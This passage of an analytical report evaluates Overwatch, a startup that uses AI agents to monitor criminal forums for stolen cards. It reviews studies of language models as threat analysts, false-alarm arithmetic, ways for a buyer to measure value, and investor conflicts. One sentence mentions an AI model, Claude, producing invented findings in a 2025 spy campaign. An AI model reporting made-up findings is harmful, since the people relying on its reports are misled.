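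For 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, the researchers found that the vendors' data overlapped by an average of only 2.5 to 4 percent, depending on how they measured it. The low overlap therefore didn't seem to arise just because the vendors were watching different criminals. Both vendors could still have been accurate, since a group may use thousands of addresses and each vendor may see a few. But then neither was seeing much of a group's activity, and a customer who bought one service would miss most of what the other knew.

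The few shared indicators reached one vendor's customers about a month later, on average, than the other's. Free feeds are also slow. Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, followed 24 of them for seven to 14 months and found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before they were listed. The researchers also warned that blocking the listed addresses could cut off many innocent users, because unrelated websites often share an address.

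These results apply only partly to Overwatch. Both studies are six years old and deal with hackers' infrastructure, whereas much of Overwatch's work is reading what people post. An agent could flag an advertisement for stolen cards within a minute of it appearing, but that would still be late if the thief had spent a week using the best cards before selling the rest. The agent would also miss any private sale. Nobody outside the industry seems to have measured either delay for card markets.

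### Language models as analysts

A language model did well in a test that resembles Overwatch's work. *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI) in Cybercrime Forums* (Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, already an old model, more than 700 conversations from three criminal forums. The model summarised each one and answered ten questions about it, such as whether anyone was targeting a large organisation. Two people checked its answers and found 96 percent of them correct. Some of the researchers worked for Flare, a company that sells threat intelligence, but they also reported the model's mistakes, such as sometimes mistaking a story about an old attack for a current threat.

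Models did worse on longer and more technical material. *Large Language Models are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 full-length threat reports. The models performed too poorly on reports of realistic size to be relied on, gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions, and were overconfident. Showing them worked examples or training them further helped only partly.

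Overconfidence is a particular problem for a company that uses people to check its AI. The cheapest arrangement is to have reviewers check only the alerts where the model's confidence is low. If its confidence is just as high when it is wrong, its mistakes go straight to the customer. A bank might then cancel thousands of good cards or spend an afternoon looking for an attack that never happened. Claude's invented findings in the 2025 spy campaign were a related fault.

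Two other tests from 2025 included stronger models. *AthenaBench*, by Alam and colleagues, tested twelve models, including GPT-5, and found that even the best were weak at identifying who was behind an attack and recommending what to do about it. *CyberSOCEval*, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, found that newer and larger models did better, but that extra reasoning time helped less than it does in mathematics or programming.

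Models have improved enormously since then, and current ones would probably score much higher on all of these tests. But criminals lie to one another, and a seller may offer last year's cards as fresh or invent a batch. However well a model reads a post, it can't confirm from the text alone that the cards are valid. Someone has to buy a sample or ask the card issuer which accounts are still open.

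### Ninety-five alerts in ten thousand

Even a very accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose Overwatch's agents read a million posts in a week and 100 of them matter to a particular bank. Suppose also that the filter catches 95 percent of the relevant posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

The filter finds 95 of the 100 relevant posts. It also produces 9,999 false alarms from the other 999,900 posts, so the bank receives 10,094 alerts. The share of alerts that are real, called precision, is less than one in a hundred. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the irrelevant posts, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly one alert in twelve would be real. The table also shows a more accurate filter and the time an analyst would need to review the alerts at two minutes each.

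| Irrelevant posts wrongly flagged | Real alerts | False alarms | Precision | Analyst's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 37 hours |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 7 hours |

The bank would need eight or nine people working full time to review the first filter's alerts, while one person could review the third's in a day. All three filters catch the same number of threats, so a vendor that advertises only its detection rate leaves out most of what the customer needs to know. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a filter that flagged nothing would classify 99.99 percent of the posts correctly.

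The same arithmetic limits how much a buyer can learn from the forum study. About 90 percent of GPT-3.5's "yes" answers to the ten questions were correct, but the researchers weren't asking it to find one post in ten thousand. Precision falls as the target gets rarer, even if the model reads posts equally well.

A second filter on the first one's alerts could help a lot. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 90 of the 95 real alerts and cut the 9,999 false ones to 100. In practice the mistakes won't be fully independent, because two language models can easily misread the same joke. Perumal describes one round of AI to find risks and another to make them relevant, which sounds a little like this arrangement. The company must know whether it brings false alarms down to a level that a small bank can handle, since it can count how many alerts its customers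 dismiss.

### What a buyer would need to measure

Precision is the easiest measure to get. A bank can take a month of alerts and count how many flagged a real threat it didn't already know about.

Measuring warning time takes a little more work. The bank can list the cards that had fraud last month, then check how many Overwatch had flagged before the first fraudulent charge, and how long before. This also shows what the product missed, which a count of alerts can't do. For the company's own kind of service, Recorded Future's *The need for cyber fraud fusion centers* similarly suggests tracking how quickly a bank acts on fraud and whether it can identify, before customers' disputes arrive, the shop where thieves copied the cards.

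The loss avoided is the hardest figure to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the warning. Suppose Overwatch finds 10,000 of a bank's cards on sale. The bank immediately replaces a random half of them, at $5 each, and leaves the other half in use under its normal checks. (Banks often don't replace every exposed card, since replacements cost money and annoy customers.) Thieves then use one in 50 of the 5,000 cards it didn't replace, and the bank loses $800 on each, or $80,000 in total. It loses $16,000 on the replaced half, because thieves had already used 20 of those cards before the warning. After the $25,000 spent on new cards, the alert has saved the bank $39,000, minus a share of Overwatch's fee.

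If the warning had come later, after thieves had used 70 of the replaced cards, the bank would have lost $56,000 on them. Including the cost of replacing the cards, it would have been $1,000 worse off than if it had done nothing. A vendor without a comparison group could still multiply all 10,000 cards by $800 and claim to have prevented $8 million of fraud. These figures are invented, but any bank with enough cards could run the test.

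Published claims in this business rarely come with such a comparison. Inscribe, which detects forged financial documents, says in its Y Combinator listing that it prevented $5.6 million of fraud losses at one customer and $3 million in eight months at another. It doesn't say how it estimated what the losses would otherwise have been. Overwatch's listing has no such figure.

The podcast Cult Products credits Overwatch's early progress partly to "proof of value", a trial in which a possible customer sees what the product finds before buying. The podcast's notes also describe a market "burned by overpromising vendors". The trials could have produced good evidence, but none of the results are public, and a trial can easily stop at a few impressive discoveries. In ICBA's *How community banks should evaluate new fintech*, which also features Bisen, a representative of another company advises bankers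 not to get "too focused on immediate ROI" (return on investment) with AI. That may be sensible for a tool whose uses are still unclear, but banks already count fraud losses precisely, so a company selling fraud warnings has less excuse for not showing a return.

### What rival startups do differently

Overwatch's $15 million is an ordinary sum for this market. Outtake raised $40 million, Aslan $20.8 million and Flagright $12.5 million, though these amounts don't show which product is best.

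Outtake also works outside the customer's systems, but it focuses on impersonation and the people behind it. SecurityBrief UK describes an Outtake tool that starts with one sign of a threat, such as a fake website, and maps other domains, accounts and campaigns that seem to belong to the same operator. Outtake says this cuts some investigations from weeks to hours. It argues that defenders already have enough alerts but struggle to act before the attacker adapts and starts again. If that is right, it weakens the case for services that mainly provide alerts. But the argument applies better to fake websites, which someone has to get taken down, than to stolen cards, which a bank can cancel by itself within minutes.

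Flagright sells software that checks a bank's or payment company's own transactions and customers for signs of laundering, and helps compliance staff handle the resulting cases. It could flag a three-week-old account that passes on everything it receives, which Overwatch can't detect. But Flagright would have no data on a batch of cards on Telegram until someone used them. A bank with enough money might reasonably buy both kinds of product, but it would have to connect them itself.

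Ballerine, another startup in the Y Combinator directory, comes closer to combining the two, but only to monitor merchants for the companies that process their card payments. It uses business registries and information from the web together with the merchants' transaction patterns. That would work better than outside monitoring alone for cases like Bisen's bookshops, because a shop with a bare website and $2 million of monthly sales looks suspicious only to someone who can see both.

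A much larger company, Dataminr, has taken a similar step in security. After it bought ThreatConnect, Dataminr (2026) launched a product that combines outside warnings with records from the customer's own computers. The product can then rank an alert about a software flaw by whether the customer runs the vulnerable program. This should reduce irrelevant alerts, although Dataminr's announcement includes no measurement of that. The product is a form of joint defence, but it does not cover payments or money laundering.

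### When the customers own shares

Visa and Capital One can see which card numbers Overwatch flagged and whether fraud followed, so they could run the tests described above with their own records. Both companies pay for the service, which is evidence that someone who controls spending there finds it useful. Large financial companies also tend to examine a small supplier's security and finances closely before hiring it.

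Visa and Capital One's backing doesn't show how much they use Overwatch's product. Garfinkle lists the customers without the size of any contract, and a trial by one team would be enough to put a company on the list. It also isn't public whether Visa and Capital One were customers before they invested. If they were, the investment suggests that they liked the product. If they invested first, they may have bought it partly to help a company they own a piece of. Venture investors also expect many of their startups to fail, so joining a $15 million round doesn't mean that either company is convinced the product works.

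Customers may be satisfied for reasons that have little to do with stopping crime. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence, and found that they cared more about saving their analysts' time than about how many threats a service caught. Most judged the services informally, without keeping figures. An AI system that reads Telegram in ten languages could surely save an analyst two hours a day, which is worth paying for. A bank could be right to renew its contract for that reason, even if its fraud losses stayed the same.

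Garfinkle doesn't name Cash App, SoFi, Stripe or DoorDash as investors, so their decisions to buy are better evidence than Visa's or Capital One's. Bisen used to lead risk teams at Stripe, so former colleagues there may have been more willing to give Bisen a meeting, but they were also in a good position to judge whether Bisen understood the problem.

Small banks may encounter the same mix of interests in the trade association that advises them. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) chose Overwatch and Sardine for its startup accelerator. According to ICBA's page on the programme, participating companies receive an initial investment from the association and may receive more later. The NewsLINK article that describes Overwatch's alerts for community banks presents the company as a graduate of that accelerator. The article says its aim is to raise awareness, not to push particular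 products. That may well be true, but ICBA probably has money in Overwatch.
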